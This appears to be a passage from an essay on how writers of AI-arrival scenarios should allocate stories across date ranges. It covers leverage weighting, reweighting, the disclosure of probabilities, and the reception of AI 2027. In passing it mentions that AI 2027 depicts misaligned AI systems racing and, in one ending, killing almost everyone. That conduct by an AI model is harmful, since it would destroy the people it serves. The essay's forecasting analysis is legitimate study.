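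Central banks choose different scenarios for different purposes. According to Adrian and colleagues, supervisors testing whether banks can survive a crisis deliberately use extreme cases, while scenarios for monetary policy usually cover large but not extreme risks. So the claim that scenarios should be divided according to the good they do through readers' actions applies most directly to sets meant to prompt action.

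### Deriving the shares

Even for a set that aims to prompt action, shares proportional to probability times leverage are best only if extra scenarios bring diminishing returns of a particular kind. Let w(i) be p(i)L(i) for a range of dates, with L(i) now standing for what a scenario achieves through its readers. Let n(i) be the number of scenarios in that range, and f(n) the benefit of having n of them. The writer wants to maximise

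Σ w(i) f(n(i))

for a fixed total number of scenarios. At the best division, moving a little space from one range to another gains nothing, so w(i)f′(n(i)) is the same for every range that has any scenarios.

If f(n) = log n, the slope is 1/n, so the condition requires w(i)/n(i) to be the same for every range. This makes n(i) proportional to w(i), which is leverage weighting. If f(n) = −1/n, the slope is 1/n², so n(i) is proportional to the square root of w(i). If f(n) = n, the slope is constant, so the range with the largest w(i) should get every scenario.

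| Benefit of n scenarios | Gain from 1 to 2 | Gain from 2 to 4 | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 2 | Everything to one range |
| log n | 0.69 | 0.69 | In proportion to w |
| −1/n | 0.5 | 0.25 | In proportion to √w |

A writer can choose between these rules by asking how much two more scenarios would add to a range that already has two. The logarithm fits if they would add as much as the second scenario did. The square root is closer if most of the benefit comes from showing readers once, in detail, that AI could arrive in those years, because later scenarios then add less. The linear rule fits if every scenario reaches readers who would otherwise have seen none.

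The square root also appears in survey design. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* gives the usual rule, which makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost of sampling one member. The squared error from a group is inversely proportional to the number sampled, so it takes the same form as the shortfall in the third row of the table.

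A scenario about 2045 may take longer to write than one about 2028 because the writer has to invent new companies, governments and technologies. If it takes four times as long, the square-root rule halves the number of such scenarios and the logarithmic rule cuts it to a quarter. A writer who doesn't want this to distort the set can make the late scenarios shorter.

### Ten scenarios by presidential term

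The table applies three sets of illustrative leverage multipliers to Kokotajlo's March forecast, which Ord's essay for Forethought divides by US presidential term. The set for readers who are ready to act comes from the Multiplier post. The other two are invented, one for readers who need a few years to prepare and one for people who build fields and institutions.

| Arrival date | Probability | Ready to act | Need a few years | Field-builders |
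|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 28% | 60% (× 3) | 13% (× 0.5) | 12% (× 0.5) |
| 2029–2032 | 35% | 25% (× 1) | 64% (× 2) | 30% (× 1) |
| 2033–2036 | 13% | 9% (× 1) | 12% (× 1) | 17% (× 1.5) |
| After 2036 | 24% | 6% (× 1/3) | 11% (× 0.5) | 41% (× 2) |

Rounded to whole scenarios, the sets look like this.

| Readers and rule | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
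| Any readers, probability only | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ready to act, logarithm | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ready to act, square root | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Need a few years, logarithm | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Need a few years, square root | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Field-builders, logarithm | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Field-builders, square root | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Under the linear rule, each group would get ten stories about a single range. Those ready to act would get the current term, those who need a few years would get the next term, and the field-builders would get the years after 2036.

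Replacing Kokotajlo's forecast with Ord's leaves the share of early dates almost unchanged, but the early period then runs to March 2031 instead of January 2029. Ord's probabilities are 20% within five years, 30% between then and 2038, and 50% later, so multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 give shares of 56%, 28% and 16%. If the multiplier of 3 applies only until March 2029, when Ord's probability reaches 10%, the shares are 35%, 46% and 19%, and three or four scenarios in ten are early instead of six.

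The choice of readers affects the split more than the choice of forecast. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, readers who are ready to act get six early scenarios, and each of the other two groups gets one. Moving from Ord's 10% to Kokotajlo's 28% multiplies the odds of the early share by 3.5. Moving from field-builders to readers who are ready to act multiplies them by eleven, because the leverage ratio rises from 0.35 to 3.9.

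For someone choosing between the March forecasts, the result therefore depends most on leverage, and above all on how soon the readers can act. The choice of forecast matters more if the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is also an option. Its upper figure is a 65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, which gives odds 17 times those from Ord's 10%. But the 65% figure is for a different milestone and assumes no deliberate slowdown.

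### Scenarios that other people have written

Readers can already learn about early arrival from existing stories, so a new set can build on them. If m(i) scenarios already cover range i, the benefit becomes w(i) log(m(i) + n(i)), and the total number of old and new scenarios in each range should be proportional to w(i). A range that already has more than its share gets no new ones.

In an invented example, readers who are ready to act have already seen five stories about arrival before 2029 and one about 2029–2032. Ten new stories would bring the total to sixteen. Applying the shares of 60%, 25%, 9% and 6% to that total gives about 9.6, 4, 1.5 and 0.9 stories, so the new ones should number 4.6, 3, 1.5 and 0.9. Rounded to whole numbers, five of the ten are early instead of six. If the readers had already seen seventeen early stories, none of the ten should be early, even though these readers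 have three times as much leverage in the current term as in the next.

Published sets cover some later dates and the possibility that AI never arrives. Examples are *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, and "Plateau", a story from CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* in which AI hits technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent. Other sets, such as the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), stop too soon to give officials much idea of what a late arrival, such as one in 2038, would be like.

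A story covers a range only while readers can still believe it, so counting titles isn't enough. In CFG's "Plateau", a shortage of data is already limiting progress by 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. AI may still stall, but readers who want to prepare for that need a newer story in which it stalls later. Stories the intended audience has never seen shouldn't count either, and a famous story should count for more than an obscure one.

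Existing coverage matters much less if the set conveys a forecast. A writer who thinks early arrival has a 28% chance can't omit it just because AI 2027 covers it, since the new set would then suggest that the writer considers it very unlikely. Someone testing a plan, however, can use any existing story that strains the plan in the right way.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

If six in ten scenarios in a set assume early arrival but the chance of early arrival is 28%, the set seems to need a note giving the probabilities. Many scenario planners would object to including them. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces their objection to Herman Kahn, who introduced scenarios to military planning at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn treated scenarios as hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities. Pierre Wack, who made the method famous at Shell in 1972,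 wanted managers to stop depending on statistical forecasts and thought that probabilities would make scenarios look like more of them. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached rough probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market, but Wilson later adopted Wack's approach.

Planners in this tradition worry that managers who see probabilities will prepare only for the most likely future, even though an unlikely one may be the most threatening. They also think that probabilities imply more precision than anyone has, and that teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is.

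Millett's reply draws on more than 100 projects, most of which used a method from the research institute Battelle that includes probabilities. He found that executives don't treat scenarios equally even when told to. They prefer the ones that interest them most, often because of wishful thinking. He argues that probabilities make them look at likely futures they would rather ignore, and also make people explain their assumptions. His answer to the question in his title is yes, when there is enough time and money and the organisation is comfortable with such numbers. He doesn't compare his projects with similar ones that left probabilities out, so his experience shows that the method is workable but not that it leads to better decisions.

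*The Scenario Culture* (2019) raises a more basic difficulty. Giving a probability to a published scenario for the price of electricity is arguably meaningless, because the price will almost certainly not follow any scenario exactly. It is also hard to design a set of scenarios that covers every possibility. Yet decision-makers will want to know which scenarios are more likely, and a planner who calls them all equally plausible is already making a judgment about their likelihood.

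Arrival dates avoid much of this difficulty. A story about 2028 has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, but arrival "before 2029" has a definite probability, and date ranges that run from now to "never" cover every possibility. A writer can therefore give the probability of the range and say that the story is only one example from it. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) tentatively suggests that the old division between plausible and probable scenarios has been unhelpful, and for arrival dates a writer can easily use both ideas.

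False precision is still a problem when forecasters disagree as much as Ord and Kokotajlo do. Adrian and colleagues report that in April 2025 the Bank of Canada, deeply uncertain about American trade policy, published two scenarios without probabilities because any single central forecast would have seemed too exact. Commercial forecasters more often give probabilities, since their clients want a single figure. A scenario writer who can't choose between two forecasts could print both forecasters' probabilities side by side, so that readers can see how far apart they are.

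### Reweighting an unequal set

Statisticians often study rare events by deliberately drawing too many of them, a method called importance sampling. They can still get an unbiased average because they correct for the excess afterwards. Let p(x) be the true probability of a case, q(x) the probability with which they draw it, and f(x) the quantity whose average they want. With n cases, the estimate is

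(1/n) Σ f(x)p(x)/q(x).

When statisticians draw a case twice as often as it occurs, they count it half as much. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, explains that the most accurate estimate generally comes from drawing cases in proportion to p(x), the probability of the case, times the size of f(x), the quantity being averaged. Replacing f(x) with leverage gives leverage weighting.

Owen's example is a software project with ten tasks and an expected length of about 18 days. In ordinary simulations, it took more than 70 days in only 2 of 10,000 runs. When Owen made every task four times longer, long delays became common, but a single run carried 43% of the total weight, and the 10,000 runs were only about as informative as five equally weighted runs. Lengthening only the four tasks that most affected the finishing date worked far better. With 200,000 runs, he estimated the chance of a long delay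 at about 3 in 100,000, with roughly 1,200 times less variance than ordinary simulation would give.

The same correction applies to the set of six, two, one and one that suits readers who are ready to act. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the four ranges is 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A reader who averages the ten scenarios gets 39%. Weighting the four ranges by Kokotajlo's probabilities gives the correct average, 29.5%.

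| Arrival date | Scenarios | Share of the set | Probability | Weight of each scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 6 | 60% | 28% | 0.47 |
| 2029–2032 | 2 | 20% | 35% | 1.75 |
| 2033–2036 | 1 | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| After 2036 | 1 | 10% | 24% | 2.4 |

Readers can recover the 29.5% only if they know the probabilities, so anyone who publishes an unequal set should print the probabilities beside the scenarios. After the correction, these ten scenarios are worth only about 6.7 equally weighted ones for computing an average, by a formula Owen gives for unequal weights. The correction also can't fix a badly chosen story, since writers pick their stories instead of drawing them at random from each range.

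Reweighting a set of scenarios cannot make up for outcomes that the set leaves out. When Adrian and colleagues applied a related method to the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, they found that the set covered the risk of a recession poorly. Even the "Credit Crunch" scenario did not allow enough for an outcome as bad as that of 2008–09, so reweighting could not make the set reflect that risk.

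Statisticians guard against this by drawing some cases according to their true probabilities. A scenario writer could allocate half the set by probability and half by leverage. For readers who are ready to act, the shares become 44%, 30%, 11% and 15%, or four, three, one and two scenarios in ten. The share for early dates is still well above their probability, and before rounding no scenario needs a weight above 2.

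Over-representation may help most when the set is small. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu consider someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before making a decision. If a disaster has a one in a million chance, and the person imagines outcomes only as often as their probability warrants, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of including it. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that the person should imagine extreme outcomes more often than that and then give each one less weight. With few cases, the corrected estimate can still lean towards the extremes, but it varies so much less that the person makes better decisions overall.

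Early arrival is far more likely than one in a million, but a small set of scenarios can easily omit it too. If a writer drew three dates at random from Ord's forecast, there would be a 73% chance that none fell before March 2029. If the writer deliberately made one of the three stories early, early arrival would make up 33% of the set despite having a probability of 10%. Readers can correct for this by giving the early story a weight of 10% instead of 33%.

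Published probabilities also make a set of scenarios easier to update. Adrian and colleagues point out that whenever the risks shift, a central bank can change the weights on its scenarios instead of adding and removing them. After the November forecasts, a scenario writer could have changed one column of figures and left all ten stories alone. If the new probabilities meant the allocation should change too, the old stories would still be usable while the writer worked on new ones.

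### Which stories can wait

The argument for doing early-world work first also applies to writing scenarios. If AI arrives before 2029, nobody will need new scenarios about a first arrival in the 2040s. If it does not, writers can produce them later, when they will know more about the technology and politics. They may have to rewrite earlier attempts anyway. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published another in June 2026, even though they described events only a few years away.

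Waiting does more harm when a scenario is meant to start a slow process. If a late scenario persuades someone to build a field that grows by 25% a year, publishing it two years later leaves the field about 36% smaller at any given date while it is still growing. To make up for the delay, the scenario would have to be 1.56 times as effective. At 10% growth, it would have to be 1.21 times as effective, which might well be possible with two more years of knowledge.

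The two groups of readers therefore need different timetables. In the set for readers ready to act, a writer can probably postpone the one story about arrival after 2036 and replace it with one about an earlier date. In the set for field-builders, the four stories about arrival after 2036 are the main reason to publish now. The writer could also start with a few pages on each late date, enough to show a possible founder why an institute would matter, and add the details in 2029.

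Postponing late stories doesn't work for the other two uses. A set that conveys a forecast has to include late dates from the start, or readers will see only the early part of the forecast. People have to test a plan before they commit to it. The student needs the branch about 2036 before January 2027, because by 2029 she will have either taken the degree or spent two years at work.

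## How readers take a scenario set that favours early dates

Readers can correct for an unequal set of scenarios if they know the writer's probabilities, but many never see them. They hear about a scenario from a newspaper or a colleague, often as little more than a title and a year. AI 2027, for example, drew almost a million people to its website within a few weeks, and its authors have since explained how they chose the date and which mistakes journalists made in reporting it.

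### How AI 2027 got its date

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, and it stayed there for another year. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, less than two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The most likely year in his forecast was still 2027. Kokotajlo later recalled that the team kept the story's dates because rewriting it would take work and because they thought moving it back by about a year would not really change its implications.

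The AI Futures Project disclosed at the time, in the first footnote to AI 2027, that its members' median date was somewhat later than the story's and that the story showed "something like our mode". Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, gave the same explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) and admitted that changing the date would also have been annoying.

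Alexander and other members of the team expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did, so Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Readers were therefore told that the story was both the most likely case, which fitted Kokotajlo's forecast, and an unusually fast case, which fitted his colleagues' forecasts. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives, reports that the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

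Leverage was not the main stated reason for the 2027 date. Lifland has said that he gave some weight to warning people that things could change very soon, but he doesn't know whether this was decisive. He also thinks it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own median and Kokotajlo's. Weighting by leverage would have moved Kokotajlo's median of 2028 earlier, so it could also have produced 2027, but that does not mean the authors used it.

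Scenarios also tend to run fast, whatever their writers' motives, because they leave out unlikely events. Lifland told AXRP that if some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include it. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63%.

Delays work the same way. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 20% chance of a six-month setback. Each step will most likely go smoothly, but the chance of no setbacks is only 11%, and the average delay is a year. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A writer who works like this has to add delays deliberately, or the story will usually finish earlier than the writer's own median forecast.

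### What journalists and critics made of it

Around the start of 2026, after the authors released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that they had moved their predicted date for the end of the world later. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine Inc., said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. But in the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%.

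In its January correction, the AI Futures Project objected that some articles had implied it was confident about 2027. Others had exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing its old mode with a new median or with a single output of the new model. Comparing 2027 with 2034 suggests a delay of seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI, a lower milestone than superintelligence, had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers also attributed the forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the project noted beside the graphs that the forecast used Lifland's estimates.

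Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted some of the blame, because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 and made Kokotajlo's estimates the default on the website. Changing the default is probably the more effective fix, since it works even if nobody reads the notes. The news of a delay was soon out of date, because by April they had moved their forecasts earlier again.

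Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases. He thinks many readers learned that AI could arrive soon, as the authors had hoped. But the title drew more attention to the date than he had expected, and some readers were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He was also disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios. Stories by people with later forecasts would have given readers a more balanced set without any change to AI 2027.

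Other critics examined the research that accompanied the story. In one version of the forecasting model, the length of task AI can complete doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of these doublings takes 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The blogger titotal pointed out that this version reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years, however short the tasks AI can complete at the start. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms, and his median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

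These flaws matter less to the story's date than readers might suppose. Kokotajlo has said that the team first took the date from his median, which rested on general arguments and a very crude early version of one model. The published models served mostly as a check. But readers who saw detailed supplements and code alongside a story set in 2027 could easily have assumed that the calculations had produced the year.

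### Grading the story, and its successor

Readers can compare a concrete story with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August it had raised this estimate to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the project dropped some older predictions from the second assessment. It is also grading its own work, and the result depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them.

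They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, a few months later than in the story, and in early 2028 at 60%. Either would be a good result for a forecast made in April 2025.

The political predictions have matched events less well. The authors think their chapter on early 2026, about AI automating coding, was very accurate, but that the one on the middle of the year was more of a miss. China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power a national priority. The authors also doubted that the leading American companies had reached the predicted level of security. Their largest error was about public attention to AI. It had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. Someone planning a response to early arrival needs to know how governments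 and voters will behave, so a nearly correct date is no reason to rely on the rest of the scenario.

The next large scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out on 9 July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto reports that 2030 was roughly the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, when he began work on it. The project changed the year so that its scenarios would cover the range of dates its members consider plausible.

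The two scenarios so far cover only the early part of the range of possible arrival dates. Their default dates, 2027 and 2030, fall in the current and next US presidential terms, which together had 63% of the probability in Kokotajlo's March forecast. Neither scenario shows what happens if AI takes until 2035 or 2045 without anyone delaying it. The second scenario's title could also mislead people who know only the first, because they may suppose that the same team has moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040.

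The authors did more to prevent misreading this time. They called the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and the point was repeated by Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. According to Hamamoto, the authors' estimates of the chance that anyone carries out the plan range from 3% to 15%, while they give 25–50% to a race at nearly full speed. Writing a 90-page story about an unlikely future isn't deceptive if the authors publish those estimates with it.

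### When the named year passes

Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that work on early arrival could make people less willing to listen to warnings about later dates. If the work became too prominent and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it could look silly when AI didn't arrive on schedule. This could happen even to an accurate forecaster. Someone may be right to give early arrival a 1% chance, he wrote, but if it doesn't happen, people who understand the subject better by then will usually think the chance was close to zero all along.

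He thought it should be possible to guard against the problem. Ord was more pessimistic in his 2026 essay for Forethought. He observed that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard about AI 2027 from journalists who presented it as a sharp prediction.

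How much credibility a forecaster should lose over a missed date depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters are equally likely to have the better model of AI progress. One gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027, which was Kokotajlo's figure according to Lifland, and the other gives 2%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 45%, since both expected that outcome. But if the reader wrongly thinks the first forecaster gave 90%, that confidence falls to 9%.

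The damage is smaller for a set of stories but follows the same pattern. In the set for readers who are ready to act, six stories in ten have AGI arriving before 2029, although the probability of that is 28%. If AGI has not arrived by then, confidence falls to 42% for a reader who knew the 28% figure and to 29% for one who took the share of stories as a 60% forecast. Both results assume that the sceptical forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving before 2029.

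Some people who discussed the title of AI 2027 online thought a later year would have been wiser. One reader suggested 2028–2030, to keep the story relevant for longer. A critic who works on AI safety accused the team of sacrificing credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before publication. In hindsight, he thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the other two titles he favoured, both of which contained the year.

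Another participant doubted that the exact year mattered much. If AI has visibly changed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will object to the title, and if it hasn't, calling the story "AI 2029" would not have prevented criticism. A later date could also mislead readers. At 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and a story that put it in 2030 would have led readers to think they had about three more years than they did.

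A danger with less than a 50% chance can still deserve a strong warning. If Ord's volcano has a 20% chance of erupting this year and doesn't erupt, the town would be foolish to fire the volcanologists. But this justifies the warning more than it justifies putting a single date on a scenario's cover. A mayor whose posters read "Eruption 2027" will find a quiet year harder to explain than one whose posters give the 20% chance.

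### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

A detailed story can also make early arrival seem more probable than the writer thinks it is. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things to be more likely together than one of them alone. They told 142 students about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

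Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was about 0.14%. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. This group's average was about 0.47%, more than three times as high, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

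AI 2027 gives many such reasons. Chinese spies steal an American model, the theft intensifies the race, and the race pushes the leading company to ignore warning signs. Each step makes the next more believable, but adding steps lowers the probability of the whole story. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goals the AI ends up with had perhaps a 10–20% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that arrival by the end of 2027 has a 20% chance, those goals 15% and the theft 50%, all independently. The combination then has a 1.5% chance. Yet a reader persuaded by the details may come away believing that arrival by the end of 2027 is more than 20% likely.

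Readers of a scenario set tend to think the most vividly described dates are more likely. These are usually the early dates, because they need less invention. A set with equal numbers of early and late stories could therefore still leave readers thinking that early arrival is more likely. The writer can reduce this effect by developing the characters and events of the late stories as fully as those of the early ones.

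Stating the probability as a count may also help. In another of their experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of men. When they asked for percentages, about two-thirds of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only about a quarter made the mistake. A writer could likewise tell readers that AI arrives by the end of 2027 in 20 of 100 possible futures, and that the story describes one of the 20.

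### Readers who speed up

Some readers may believe the date and ignore the danger. An investor who expects AI to transform the economy in two years may put money into the leading companies, and a government may decide that it has to build such AI first. A few such readers could undo much of the good. Suppose twenty people act on a scenario. Nineteen each reduce the risk by one unit, and the other speeds up the race to build AI and adds ten. The risk falls by nine units, instead of the twenty it would have fallen if everyone had reduced it. If that one person adds nineteen, the risk doesn't fall at all.

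Early dates probably make governments more inclined to race. A state that expects superintelligence in 2045 has time to negotiate, while one that expects it in 2028 may think that talks would only waste its lead. On the other hand, AI 2027 gives governments little reason to want to win the race. In its racing ending, both the American and Chinese AI systems are misaligned, and the humans on both sides lose.

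There is little evidence either way. One researcher who published work on early arrival had worried that it would attract investors, but says this did not really happen. In his experience, most people who sincerely expect powerful AI soon are frightened by it. The venture capitalists he encountered mostly wanted to fund small companies that build products on existing models, and he noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price. He admits that the people who contact him are not a fair sample.

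Belief in early arrival does lead some people to invest. In his launch post for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cited the early investment in Anthropic by a team member's firm as evidence of forecasting skill. In August, the AI 2027 team graded its predictions and found no sign that China had begun the national effort the scenario predicted for mid-2026. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't show what China would have done if nobody had written the scenario.

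### The precedent of RCP8.5

Climate scientists have had a similar problem for longer. RCP8.5 is one of four greenhouse gas pathways that researchers developed around 2010 so that different climate models could run the same experiments. It is the highest of the four, with 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre by 2100, and it combines rapid population growth, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. It was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then, and its developers called it "a scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions" in the title of their 2011 paper.

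Many scientists and journalists presented the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect if governments did nothing new. The other three pathways all assumed some limit on emissions, so RCP8.5 was the only one available as a no-policy case. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and they asked their colleagues to label it as an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%. But fifteen years of agreement are weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most in later decades.

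Something partly similar happened with AI 2027. It described its date accurately, but other people left out that description when they retold the story. Readers who wanted an equally detailed account of a later arrival had few to choose from, just as the climate researchers had no milder no-policy pathway.

But 2027 was the most likely year in the lead author's forecast, so AI 2027 was a less extreme case than RCP8.5. The comparison fits his co-authors' views better, since Alexander put the story at the 80th percentile for speed. RCP8.5 also came to look less likely as clean energy became cheaper and governments adopted climate policies, whereas forecasters moved AI dates earlier during 2026. The world will soon know whether AI arrived in 2027, but a misleading pathway to 2100 can stay in use for decades.

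Climate researchers can also reuse much of what they learn from an extreme pathway. A study of what three degrees of warming does to harvests remains roughly useful even if the world reaches three degrees forty years later than in RCP8.5. A story about AI in 2027 is harder to reuse, because by 2045 other countries and companies may be in the lead.

### Labels and honesty

The experience with RCP8.5 and AI 2027 suggests that an accurate label does little good if it's easy to leave out, but experiments suggest it can help people who do see it. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood the UN climate panel's terms for probabilities, such as "very likely". Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words. Anne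 Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving a numerical range with a figure only slightly lowered people's trust in the figure. Scenario writers can therefore probably admit uncertainty and still be believed.

Neither study tested stories. A researcher could easily do so by giving several groups the same scenario, with the probability in the title, in a footnote or nowhere, and asking them a week later when the writer expects AI to arrive. Until somebody does, Hamamoto's guide is a small piece of favourable evidence, because it correctly presents AI 2040 as a recommendation and reports the authors' odds. But Hamamoto reread the scenario and its supplements before updating the guide, which a journalist on a deadline may not do.

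An unequal set is dishonest when it works only because readers mistake its shares for probabilities. Suppose a writer sets six stories in ten before 2029 but thinks the chance is 28%. The writer loses nothing by printing the 28% if readers would still prepare after seeing it, but if they would stop, the writer was relying on a false belief. A writer who thinks an exaggerated impression leads readers to the right action, because they wrongly treat anything below 50% as if it won't happen, can make that argument openly, as Ord does with the volcano. Readers who discover that someone has managed their beliefs have good reason to distrust the next warning.

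Disclosure removes the fault if it lets readers work out what the writer expects and why the set differs from that expectation. For the set of ten, two sentences would give readers most of this information: "Six of these stories have AI matching top experts before 2029. We think the chance of that is 28%, and we wrote more of them because our readers can do most about those years." The writer should also say whose forecast it is and when they made it. The footnote to AI 2027 gave "our mode" for a team whose members' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, and Kokotajlo's median moved three more times in the nine months after publication.

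Scenario writers must give their real reason for choosing a date. Alexander told readers that the date was chosen partly for convenience. Although this is a less impressive reason than leverage, giving it was more honest than inventing an argument about leverage afterwards.

The note also has to be where people will see it. A journalist may quote one story out of ten, so each needs its own probability near the top. If a single story has a year in its title, the subtitle is the natural place for the note. Writers can't control headlines, but they can foresee some mistakes. Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference between his median and his mode, but after the coverage of AI 2027, the next writer who puts a year in a title should expect that reaction.
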